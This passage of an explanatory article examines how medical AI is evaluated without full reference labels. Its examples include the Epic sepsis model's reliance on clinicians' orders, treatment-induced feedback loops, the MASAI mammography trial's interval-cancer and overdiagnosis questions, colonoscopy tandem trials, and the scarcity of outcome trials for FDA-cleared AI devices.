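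Langius-Wiffen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not re-read the scans on which the AI and the report agreed, but say this would not have affected the comparison between the two. That is nearly right for missed clots. If both had missed the same 50 additional clots, sensitivity would be 90.5% for the AI and 85.7% for the reports, and the AI would still have found 6% more clots than the reports. The comparison is therefore more trustworthy than the AI's measured sensitivity of 96.8%, provided the readers who re-read the disputed scans were impartial.

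Specificity is harder to trust. A similar study of the same software by Cheikh and colleagues, on 1,202 patients, reported a specificity of 95.8%, compared with 99.9% in the Dutch study. Its false-alarm rate among patients labelled as free of clots was therefore about 50 times as high. The two studies had different patients and different people settling disagreements, and we cannot tell from either study how much each difference contributed.

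The FDA's remedy is to also check a random sample of the cases where the tests agree. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* gives a method for calculating sensitivity and specificity from such a sample without assuming that the tests' errors are unrelated. In the lung study, suppose blinded readers had examined a random 300 of the 2,588 scans that both called clear and found 3 clots. That would imply that about 26 clots were missed by both and that the AI's sensitivity was 93.4%. Checking a sample of the 633 scans that both called positive would give an estimate of how many false alarms they shared.

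Re-examining disagreements is still useful for finding out why they occurred. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports the results of extra laboratory tests on samples for which the panel and the comparison method disagreed, but does not use those results to recalculate the panel's accuracy.

### Predictions that follow the doctor's suspicion

An AI may be relying on doctors' judgement even if the people who set the labels never see its output. For example, a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, and that order enters the record before the patient meets the official criteria. An AI that uses the order will seem to predict sepsis, although the doctor already suspected it.

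In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the first version of the Epic sepsis model on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The model calculated a risk score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and the hospital's alert threshold was 6. The researchers looked for four signs that doctors already suspected sepsis: orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, or a test for lactate, which often rises in severe illness. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

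They then scored the model three times, using each patient's highest score in the period allowed.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity at the alert threshold | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of suspicion or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranks patients no better than chance. Its positive predictive value of 5% is about the same as the share of all hospitalisations that involved sepsis, so an alert at that stage gave doctors no new information.

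In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, researcher Jenna Wiens said she suspected that some of the model's inputs encode doctors' suspicion of sepsis. Antibiotics were one of those inputs. But the model also had less information early on. The typical septic patient had 22 recorded laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria.

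To separate the two explanations, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before the first sign of suspicion. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15, compared with 0.09 for the simple model, so reliance on doctors' orders probably explains only part of the Epic model's drop.

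The AUROC also depends on which order counts as the moment of recognition. It was 0.61 for predictions made before fluids and 0.53 for those made before blood cultures. A lactate test was the first sign of recognition in almost half of the hospitalisations, but a doctor who has ordered one may not yet have decided to treat, so an alert at that point could still save time. However, Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the time to antibiotics did not improve when a hospital used the model.

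Dutta and colleagues applied this check to version 2 in 2024. For predictions made before orders for cultures or antibiotics, AUROC did not fall under the Sepsis-3 or Adult Sepsis Event definitions and fell slightly under SEP-1. For predictions made before the first lactate order, AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

### When treatment prevents the predicted event

A useful alert leads doctors to prevent the event it predicted, which makes the alert look wrong. Suppose an AI flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If treatment prevents deterioration in 30 of those 40, only 10 deteriorate, and the alert appears to be right 10% of the time instead of 40%.

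| | Without treatment | After doctors act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| AUROC of the alert | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The more cases treatment prevents, the lower the measured sensitivity and positive predictive value. Both would be zero if treatment prevented all 40 cases and would stay at their original values if it prevented none.

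*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and a steroid, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the AI seems to have overestimated the risk because its warning led to effective treatment.

Retraining on these results can undo the benefit. In the example, patients like the 100 flagged ones have a 10% risk in the new data. If the hospital sends alerts only above 20%, the retrained model will stop flagging them, doctors will stop treating them early, and 40 of the next 100 will deteriorate.

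A low positive predictive value can also mean that most of the flagged patients were never in danger. If only 10 of the 100 flagged patients had ever been in danger and treatment had done nothing, the hospital would have the same counts. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow the AI's recommendations. If they rarely do, treatment cannot explain the missing events. If they usually do, treatment might explain them, but the hospital still needs to know what would have happened to these patients without it.

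### When a prediction brings about its own outcome

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts, if doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. An AI predicts a 9% chance for a patient with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so doctors do not use the machine and the patient dies. When the hospital retrains the AI on such cases, the predicted chance falls to zero. Even if ECMO improves enough to save these patients, the hospital's data will never show it, because they don't receive the treatment.

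van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this can happen without any loss of accuracy. In their example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer, then decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. An AI predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy, although fast-growing tumours respond to it better.

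Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive six months. If a new policy withholds radiotherapy from the second group, only 20 of them survive. Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the AI's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

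AUROC can therefore rise after deployment even though the model harms patients, or fall even though it helps them, depending on which patients doctors treated before and which they treat now.

| Treatment before the AI | Treatment with the AI | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
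| Everyone | Only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example is in the first row. The last row covers an alert that prompts treatment for the first time, as with the 100 flagged patients, where AUROC fell because treatment worked.

The table applies only if the AI sorts patients into two groups by a single characteristic, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Few real hospitals meet these conditions. The researchers offer the table as a way to look for harm from models already deployed without a proper trial, and do not recommend relying on it for new models. In their simulations, harmful models kept or improved their AUROC even when treatment effects were moderate, which suggests that the problem is not limited to unusual cases.

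Calibration is more informative here. Before the policy change, the AI correctly predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but afterwards only 20% of such patients survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed anyone's outcome. Either doctors treated patients as they had before, or the changes in treatment made no difference. A model that changes outcomes, for better or worse, must therefore lose some calibration.

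A hospital could notice the drop from 40% to 20% by comparing predicted with observed survival in each group. But if it then recalibrates the model to predict 20%, the gap between predicted and observed survival disappears while the policy stays in place. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, guidance from US and European regulators on monitoring AI concentrates on predictive performance, which would not protect patients from this.

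### Silent evaluation

In a silent evaluation, clinicians never see the AI's output, so the evaluation cannot change anyone's care. Dutta and colleagues ran one on version 2 of the sepsis model. Some hospitals call silent evaluation shadow mode, as in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

During a silent evaluation, doctors still treat patients on their own judgement. Suppose the AI flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors recognise 20 of those 40 without the AI's help, and treatment saves 15 of them, so the evaluation records 25 deteriorations. That 25% is the rate at which flagged patients come to harm under current care, which is what a hospital considering the AI needs to know. But it understates how often the AI was right, because the 15 patients who were saved count as false alarms.

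In a silent evaluation, clinicians don't see the AI's output, but the AI can still use their orders as input. The evaluation should therefore also score the predictions made before clinicians acted, as Dutta and colleagues did. The labels can still be biased if staff see the AI's output when they later judge its flags. Most importantly, a silent evaluation cannot show whether doctors would respond to the alerts or whether patients would benefit.

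*Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (Adelaide University, 2026) reports that *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no clear guidelines for these trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in clinical use, found that terms and reporting differ from study to study. Two silent trials of the same AI may therefore not be comparable.

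### Withholding some alerts at random

Once the AI is in use, a hospital can keep part of this protection by choosing at random which alerts to show. Suppose the AI flags 200 patients, and the hospital shows the alert for 100 of them and withholds it for the rest. If 10 patients deteriorate in the first group and 25 in the second, the alerts prevented about 15 cases per 100 patients flagged. With groups this small, the confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 5 to 25. The alert's positive predictive value under usual care, measured in the withheld group, is 25%. The hospital would have measured 10% if it had shown every alert.

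Withholding an alert is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether it helps. Comparing patients with and without alerts works less well if doctors learn from the alerts they see and start to treat similar patients earlier, since the two groups then become more alike. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer to randomise caregivers rather than patients, giving only some caregivers access to the AI.

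The same logic applies when the hospital already gives a treatment to everyone above a cut-off. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, studied a hospital that phones discharged patients to prevent readmission. Pausing the calls would give unbiased data, but the hospital would have to find other work for the team that makes them. Assigning the calls at random keeps the team equally busy, and the hospital can use the patients who receive no call to measure how well a model predicts readmission without the intervention.

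This leaves the treated patients out of the evaluation. Chen and colleagues include them by using a model, fitted to the untreated group, to estimate each person's risk of readmission without a call. A treated patient with an estimated risk of 40% then counts as 0.4 of a readmitted patient and 0.6 of one who was not readmitted. A second calculation starts from the treated patients' actual outcomes and removes the estimated effect of the call. The final AUROC combines the average of the two calculations with the untreated group's result.

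A test of this approach used a trial of 1,518 patients to compare Epic's readmission model with the simpler LACE index that the hospital was using. An 80% chance of detecting that the Epic model was better required over 1,000 patients using the untreated group alone, but about 200 with the reweighted patients included.

Needing fewer patients does not prove that the method is accurate, since a biased method can also detect differences with a small sample. Simply averaging the AUROCs of the treated and untreated groups, which Chen and colleagues show to be biased, needed only about 500 patients. Better evidence comes from urine infections, for which laboratory tests had shown whether each patient's bacteria resisted each of two antibiotics, so the researchers knew both outcomes for every patient. With samples of up to 1,000 patients, their method ranked 31 models more accurately than the untreated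 group alone did, whereas simple averaging ranked them less accurately. The method still depends on good estimates of risk, which are hard to get from a small trial.

### Estimating what would have happened without treatment

Without randomisation, researchers can try to estimate untreated outcomes from patients who went untreated. These patients are usually less ill than those treated, so their results need weighting.

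Suppose that half of the 100 flagged patients have low blood pressure. Without treatment, 60% of these patients and 20% of the others would deteriorate, 40 patients in total. Doctors treat 40 of the 50 with low blood pressure and 10 of the other 50.

| | Untreated patients | Of whom deteriorate | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 10 | 6 | 50/10 = 5 | 30 |
| Normal blood pressure | 40 | 8 | 50/40 = 1.25 | 10 |
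| All | 50 | 14 | | 40 |

The raw rate among untreated patients is 14 in 50, or 28%. Inverse-probability weighting, applied here to missing untreated outcomes instead of missing labels, gives the correct rate of 40%.

The assumptions are the same as for missing labels. The records must contain everything that affected both the doctors' choice and the patient's outcome. If doctors also treated patients because of unrecorded signs of illness, the estimate would be too low. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of going untreated. Chen and colleagues point out that weighting therefore fails when a hospital follows a fixed rule. If every patient who scores above 10 gets a phone call, there are no untreated patients in that group to weight.

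When a fixed rule determines who qualifies for treatment, researchers can also compare patients just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups are much alike, so a sudden difference in their outcomes probably comes from the treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this design to models and thresholds that change during the study. For example, a patient with a 12% risk might qualify for treatment while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%, so the study has treated and untreated patients at the same risk. The design estimates the effect of qualifying for treatment, whether or not the patient receives it, and the estimate is most reliable for patients near the threshold.

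Researchers also need to say what "without treatment" means. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) distinguishes a patient's risk without a particular treatment from the risk if doctors do nothing. Each risk requires its own estimate of how long patients would have survived, and a model that predicts one well may look badly calibrated against the other.

### Monitoring a model already in use

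Evidence from one version of an AI may not apply to the next. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) uses data on judges' decisions, rather than doctors', to simulate a trial in which a risk score triggered alerts for 28.1% of people. Lowering the threshold raised that share to 80.2%, and a retrained model flagged 45.6%. The trial had no direct evidence about people flagged only by the new versions, so the method gives a range for each new version's effect rather than a single figure.

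Hospitals can track patients' outcomes after deployment, but van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that a before-and-after comparison also picks up every other change in care over that time. Continuing to withhold a small random share of alerts gives the hospital a comparison group from the same months, but this becomes hard to defend once there is good evidence that the alerts save lives.

Clinicians could also check a random sample of the AI's outputs, so that the label comes from their judgement of each case rather than from an outcome that treatment may have altered. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes this for AI "judges", programs that check the work of other medical AI, such as software that writes consultation notes. A judge that blocks unsafe outputs affects patients, so measuring its performance raises the same problems as measuring that of an alert.

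The paper proposes tracking disagreement between clinicians and the judge on a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up departures from the expected rate. If clinicians normally disagree with the judge on 10% of audited cases, each disagreement adds 0.9 to the total and each agreement subtracts 0.1. The total stays near zero while nothing changes, but reaches 10 after 100 cases if the rate has doubled. A rising total may reflect a change in the judge, the software it checks or the mix of patients, so the paper recommends responding to a high total with a review proportionate to the risk. Switching the judge off might remove a safeguard, so the hospital should check that its fallback works before it starts using the judge.

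## Follow-up and randomised trials in place of a reference test

Treatment can make patients' outcomes unreliable as labels, but outcomes can also supply labels that no test provides. If the readers of a mammogram miss a cancer, it will usually grow until the woman or her doctor notices it. Researchers can therefore estimate how many cancers screening misses from interval cancers, which are found between a clear screen and the next one.

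In *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets*, Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues (2022), working with the UK National Screening Committee's AI task group, recommend differential verification for breast screening, with long-term follow-up for women who screen negative. They note that this reduces verification bias but does not remove it.

### Which later cancers count as missed

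Some interval cancers were not visible at screening or did not yet exist. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing suspicious in the other 82. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 interval cancers that followed 3D mammography. Radiologists classed 8 as clear misses and 19 as invisible, and found faint signs in the remaining 19. Reviewers who know that a cancer followed tend to see more in an image than the original reader could, so the shares with visible signs may be too high.

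An AI gave raised risk scores to 27 of the same 46 cases but marked the right place in only 16. Counting every raised score as a detection would credit the AI with 11 cancers it had not located.

Measured sensitivity also depends on the length of follow-up. In the British mammograms described at the start, the screening services found 876 cancers at the time, another 336 surfaced before the next screen (interval cancers), and the next screen found 789. The services' sensitivity was 72% (876/1,212) if only interval cancers count as missed, and 44% if the next screen's cancers count too. If follow-up had ended after a few months, sensitivity would have been close to 100%, because few missed cancers would have surfaced.

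Most researchers find interval cancers by linking the list of screened women to a cancer registry. An interval cancer missing from the registry then counts as a correct all-clear. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an early analysis of the Swedish MASAI trial, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues made up for reporting delays by checking the medical records of every woman called back. That check cannot find interval cancers, which occur among the tens of thousands of women who were not called back. If a registry lacked a tenth of the interval cancers, a sensitivity of 74% would appear as 76%.

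### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was, as far as Lång and colleagues know, the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet* in January. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two ways of reading their mammograms.

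In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score and, for scores of 8 or more, could also see marks on suspicious areas. They had instructions to call back the riskiest 1% of women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

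The table combines the interval cancer results with screening results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
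| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and screening found 29% more cancers in it.

### Non-inferior, but not shown to be better

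The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Lång and colleagues designed the trial to test *non-inferiority*, which means ruling out a result worse than a limit fixed in advance. They were willing to accept up to 20% more interval cancers because the AI would reduce reading so much. The whole confidence interval lies below the corresponding limit of 1.20, so the trial showed non-inferiority.

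Superiority was a secondary hypothesis. To show it, the whole confidence interval for the ratio of interval-cancer rates would have had to lie below 1, but it ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The groups differed by 11 cancers. If the two methods missed equally many, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about 41% of the time. The AI group had 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

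Much of the coverage treated the 12% reduction as established. Lund University's announcement listed it as a finding without a confidence interval. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases", and a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the reduction clinically relevant. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* reported that AI had improved the outcomes of patients with breast cancer, which the trial did not measure.

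Even the non-inferiority result was close. By the usual formula, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have raised the upper confidence limit to 1.21, above the margin. If both groups had had 93, the interval would have run from about 0.75 to 1.33, and the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority. With so few interval cancers, the trial could show non-inferiority only if AI-supported reading did somewhat better than standard reading. If the registry had also missed a tenth of the interval cancers in both groups, the ratio would still have been 0.88, but the upper limit would have been 1.20.

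### What the sensitivity figures leave out

Gommers and colleagues found a statistically significant gain in sensitivity (p = 0.031). The published percentages match this calculation:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

That gives 338/420 for the AI group and 262/355 for the control group. The denominators should be similar, because randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Chance seldom produces a gap that large (the ratio is 1.18, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.02 to 1.36). Some of the 65 may match cancers still undiagnosed in the control group, and others may be cancers that would never have come to light.

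The gain in sensitivity depends on which explanation is right, and on whether the difference in interval cancers was real.

| Assumption | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 338/420 = 80.5% | 262/355 = 73.8% | 6.7 points |
| Both groups had 93 interval cancers | 338/431 = 78.4% | 262/355 = 73.8% | 4.6 points |
| The 65 extra cancers were harmless and should not count | 273/355 = 76.9% | 262/355 = 73.8% | 3.1 points |
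| The control group had 65 more cancers, all missed | 338/420 = 80.5% | 262/420 = 62.4% | 18.1 points |

If both groups had the same number of interval cancers, about two thirds of the gain, or 4.6 points, would remain. All of it would come from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. The formula counts these as successes whether or not they were dangerous, so an AI that only helped radiologists find 76 extra harmless cancers would produce the same 4.6 points. But if the control group's radiologists missed 65 cancers that have not yet been found, the published gain is much too small.

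Equal specificity does not rule out overdiagnosis either, because a woman treated for a harmless cancer does have cancer under the microscope and so counts as a true positive.

### Are the extra cancers overdiagnosis?

**Overdiagnosis** is the detection of a disease that would never have caused harm. Doctors cannot identify it in a single patient, because they treat the cancers they find and so never learn what would have happened without treatment. Researchers have to estimate it by comparing groups, and the result depends heavily on the method. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites estimates from about 10% to more than 50% of cancers.

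In situ cancers, which have not grown beyond the place where they began, are the first concern for overdiagnosis. Screening found 68 of these in the AI group and 45 in the control group. A simulation in *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* suggests that about 20% of in situ cancers detected by two-yearly screening are overdiagnosed. At that rate, about 5 of the 23 extra cases would be overdiagnosed. The share could be higher among cases that only the AI detects. Lång and colleagues acknowledge that AI may be oversensitive to calcium deposits, a typical sign of in situ cancer. They cite a study in which an older kind of detection software found 34% more in situ cancers but no more invasive ones.

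The researchers base their answer on the types of cancer found. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, mostly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Of the 23 extra in situ cancers, 12 were of the highest grade, and the number of the lowest grade did not increase. The researchers conclude that AI contributes to the early detection of clinically relevant cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, correctly describes the fall in interval cancers as non-significant, but presents the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit "rather than overdiagnosis".

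This evidence makes it unlikely that the AI mainly finds trivial in situ cancers. It is weaker evidence against overdiagnosis of invasive cancers, because an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would also be small and not have spread. Only 21 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the more aggressive types. The other 32 or so were presumably luminal A, which tends to grow most slowly.

Later screening rounds would be more informative. The gap of 65 should shrink as cancers surface in the control group if the AI found dangerous cancers early, but it should persist if the extra cancers were harmless. MASAI covered one round, which two of the radiologists Hall interviewed gave as a reason for caution. The comparison also requires both groups to have standard reading at the next screen, but Lund University says many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI. If AI supports the next reading for both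 groups, it will find harmless cancers in the control group too, and the gap will close even if all 65 were overdiagnosed.

Advanced disease is a better measure, because finding harmless cancers cannot reduce it. The AI group had 38 interval cancers that were larger than 2 cm or otherwise more advanced, compared with 48 in the control group. It had 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive types, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues present these counts descriptively. The confidence intervals for the two ratios between the groups are about 0.5 to 1.2 and 0.5 to 1.1, so the results are encouraging but could be due to chance.

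Another trial, ScreenTrustMRI, made advanced disease its main outcome. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how an AI picked out women whose mammograms looked clear but who had risk scores in the top 6.9%. Those who agreed to take part were randomly assigned to MRI or no MRI. The main outcome is an interval cancer, an invasive tumour over 15 mm or cancer in the lymph nodes within 27 months. A small cancer found by MRI doesn't count towards it, so overdiagnosis cannot make MRI look better. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was more than five times rarer with MRI. Every woman in the trial had a high AI score, so this shows the value of MRI for women the AI selects, but not whether the AI selects them better than another method would.

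Data on deaths from breast cancer would be the most convincing evidence but the slowest to collect. Lång told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". If so, MASAI's detection gain still needs a matching fall in interval cancers before it can be taken as evidence of fewer deaths. Lång and colleagues point out that 3D mammography also finds more cancers but has not been convincingly shown to reduce interval cancers.

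### What each design can estimate

None of the following designs requires a label for everyone.

| Design | What it can estimate | What it cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One group screened and followed up | Cancers found and interval cancers, and from these a rough sensitivity | Whether another method would have done better on the same women |
| Two methods applied to the same images | Relative sensitivity and relative false-positive rate | Interval cancers under each method separately |
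| Patients assigned at random | Differences in interval cancers, advanced disease and deaths | Sensitivity, unless the extra cancers can be explained |
| Clinics assigned at random | The same differences, including changes in how staff work | Small differences, unless there are many clinics |

Reading the same images with both methods is the most efficient way to compare detection. The Swedish paired trial ScreenTrustCAD included 55,581 women and estimated the ratio of cancers found at between 1.00 and 1.09. MASAI included nearly twice as many women, but its estimate was less precise, between 1.09 and 1.51. One of its groups may by chance have had more cancers than the other, which can't happen when both methods are used on the same women.

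In a paired study, doctors treat every woman whose cancer either method finds, so the study cannot show what would have happened if a cancer found by only one method had gone untreated. The interval cancers are those that both methods missed. Follow-up therefore helps estimate these shared misses, which the paired results leave out, but it cannot show which method would leave fewer interval cancers if used alone.

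A paired study of independent readings also cannot measure the AI's effect on radiologists. Lång and colleagues wanted the risk score to influence their radiologists, expecting them to call back fewer healthy women with low scores and miss fewer cancers in women with high scores. They could test this only by letting the radiologists see the score.

The same radiologists read for both MASAI groups, so what they learned from the AI's marks might have improved their unaided reading and narrowed the difference between the groups. Randomising whole clinics prevents this, but the trial then needs more women, because women at the same clinic resemble each other. The number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of women per clinic and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 5,000 women per clinic, a correlation of 0.0002 doubles the number needed.

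### Examining the same patient twice

Follow-up works less well for the bowel, because colorectal cancer usually takes many years to develop from polyps (small growths in the lining of the bowel) and doctors remove the polyps they find. A second examination can show the same day whether the first missed any. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, names colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps clinicians find abnormalities, and randomised trials have tested it in both. In colonoscopy, the AI marks possible polyps on the live video.

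In a repeat-examination trial, each patient has two colonoscopies in a row, one with AI and one without, in random order. The doctor removes every polyp found the first time, so any polyp found the second time must have been missed the first time. The measured miss rate is the number of polyps found at the second examination divided by the total found across the two.

Suppose the patients in each group have 300 polyps in total, colonoscopy finds 80% of them with AI and 60% without, and the two examinations' errors are unrelated.

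| Order of examinations | Found first | Found second | Measured miss rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI, then without | 240 | 36 | 36/276 = 13% | 20% |
| Without AI, then with | 180 | 96 | 96/276 = 35% | 40% |

Both measured miss rates are too low because the second examination also misses polyps. The comparison also overstates the AI's benefit. The AI appears to prevent 63% of misses but actually prevents 50%, because the more sensitive AI-assisted examination follows the unaided one in one group, and the order is reversed in the other. Using AI for the second examination in both groups would give miss rates of 17% when the first examination used AI and 35% when it didn't, a reduction of 52%.

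Polyps that neither examination can detect, such as those hidden behind a fold, are not counted. If each group had 50 such polyps, the true miss rates would be 31% and 49%, but the measured rates would not change. Many small polyps would never become cancer, so a lower miss rate raises the same question about overdiagnosis as the extra cancers in MASAI.

### Counting outcomes instead of correct answers

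The argument for not measuring accuracy is that patients benefit from a test only through the care that follows it. If researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without an AI and then count deaths or serious illness, they don't need to know which patients had the disease on the day of the test. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, including in undetected disease, apart from chance differences. The count also includes deaths and serious illness caused by false alarms and unnecessary treatment, which sensitivity doesn't measure.

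The drawback is size. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The first two rows below use MASAI's rates, the third uses the British interval cancer rate from the start, and the last two use assumed rates.

| Outcome | Rate with usual care | Change to detect | People needed in each group |
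|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 per 1,000 | 29% more | 42,000 |
| Interval cancers, Sweden | 1.76 per 1,000 | 12% fewer | 580,000 |
| Interval cancers, UK | 2.9 per 1,000 | 12% fewer | 350,000 |
| Deaths from breast cancer | 3 per 1,000 | 5% fewer | 2,000,000 |
| Deaths among patients with sepsis | 150 per 1,000 | 30% fewer | 860 |

An English trial called EDITH may be large enough to detect a 12% fall in interval cancers. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun, and CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, or about £14 per woman. If it divides the women evenly between reading with and without AI, it will be about the size the table gives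 for detecting that fall. With three years between screens, a full count of interval cancers would take about six years from the start.

Software can change before a trial reports its results. MASAI's main result came out nearly five years after the first woman enrolled, and by then Transpara 1.7, the version it tested, was no longer the newest. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7, but to no more of the interval cancers (44.5%, against 45.0% with version 1.7). This suggests that the update would not have made the trial's triage less safe, but it does not show that the newer version finds more of the cancers radiologists miss.

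Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms to test later versions of the AI. That is much cheaper than a new trial, but it brings back the problem of missing labels. If a new version flags a woman who was not called back and had no interval cancer, nobody can tell whether it found a hidden cancer or raised a false alarm.

### Three devices out of 1,357

Few manufacturers produce this kind of evidence. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices and published, peer-reviewed results for 12. Only three devices had been evaluated on outcomes that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. In 28 of the 34 trials, the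 main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. An earlier survey, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found data from randomised trials for 6 of 691 devices.

The count of three is probably too low. The researchers found trials mainly through registration numbers in the FDA's own summaries, so they could easily have missed a trial that a university ran after a device went on sale. They acknowledge that they may also have missed manufacturers' unpublished studies and unregistered trials. MASAI would probably not have counted, because an interval cancer rate is an indirect measure by their definition. Even if the true number were ten times as high, about 98% of the devices would still have no such evidence.

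Abulibdeh and colleagues blame the lack of trials more on incentives than on technical difficulty. Most AI devices reach the US market by showing "substantial equivalence" to an existing product, which does not require a new trial. Insurers may pay for an authorised device whether or not it helps patients, and a trial can take years, by which time the company may no longer sell the software it tested.

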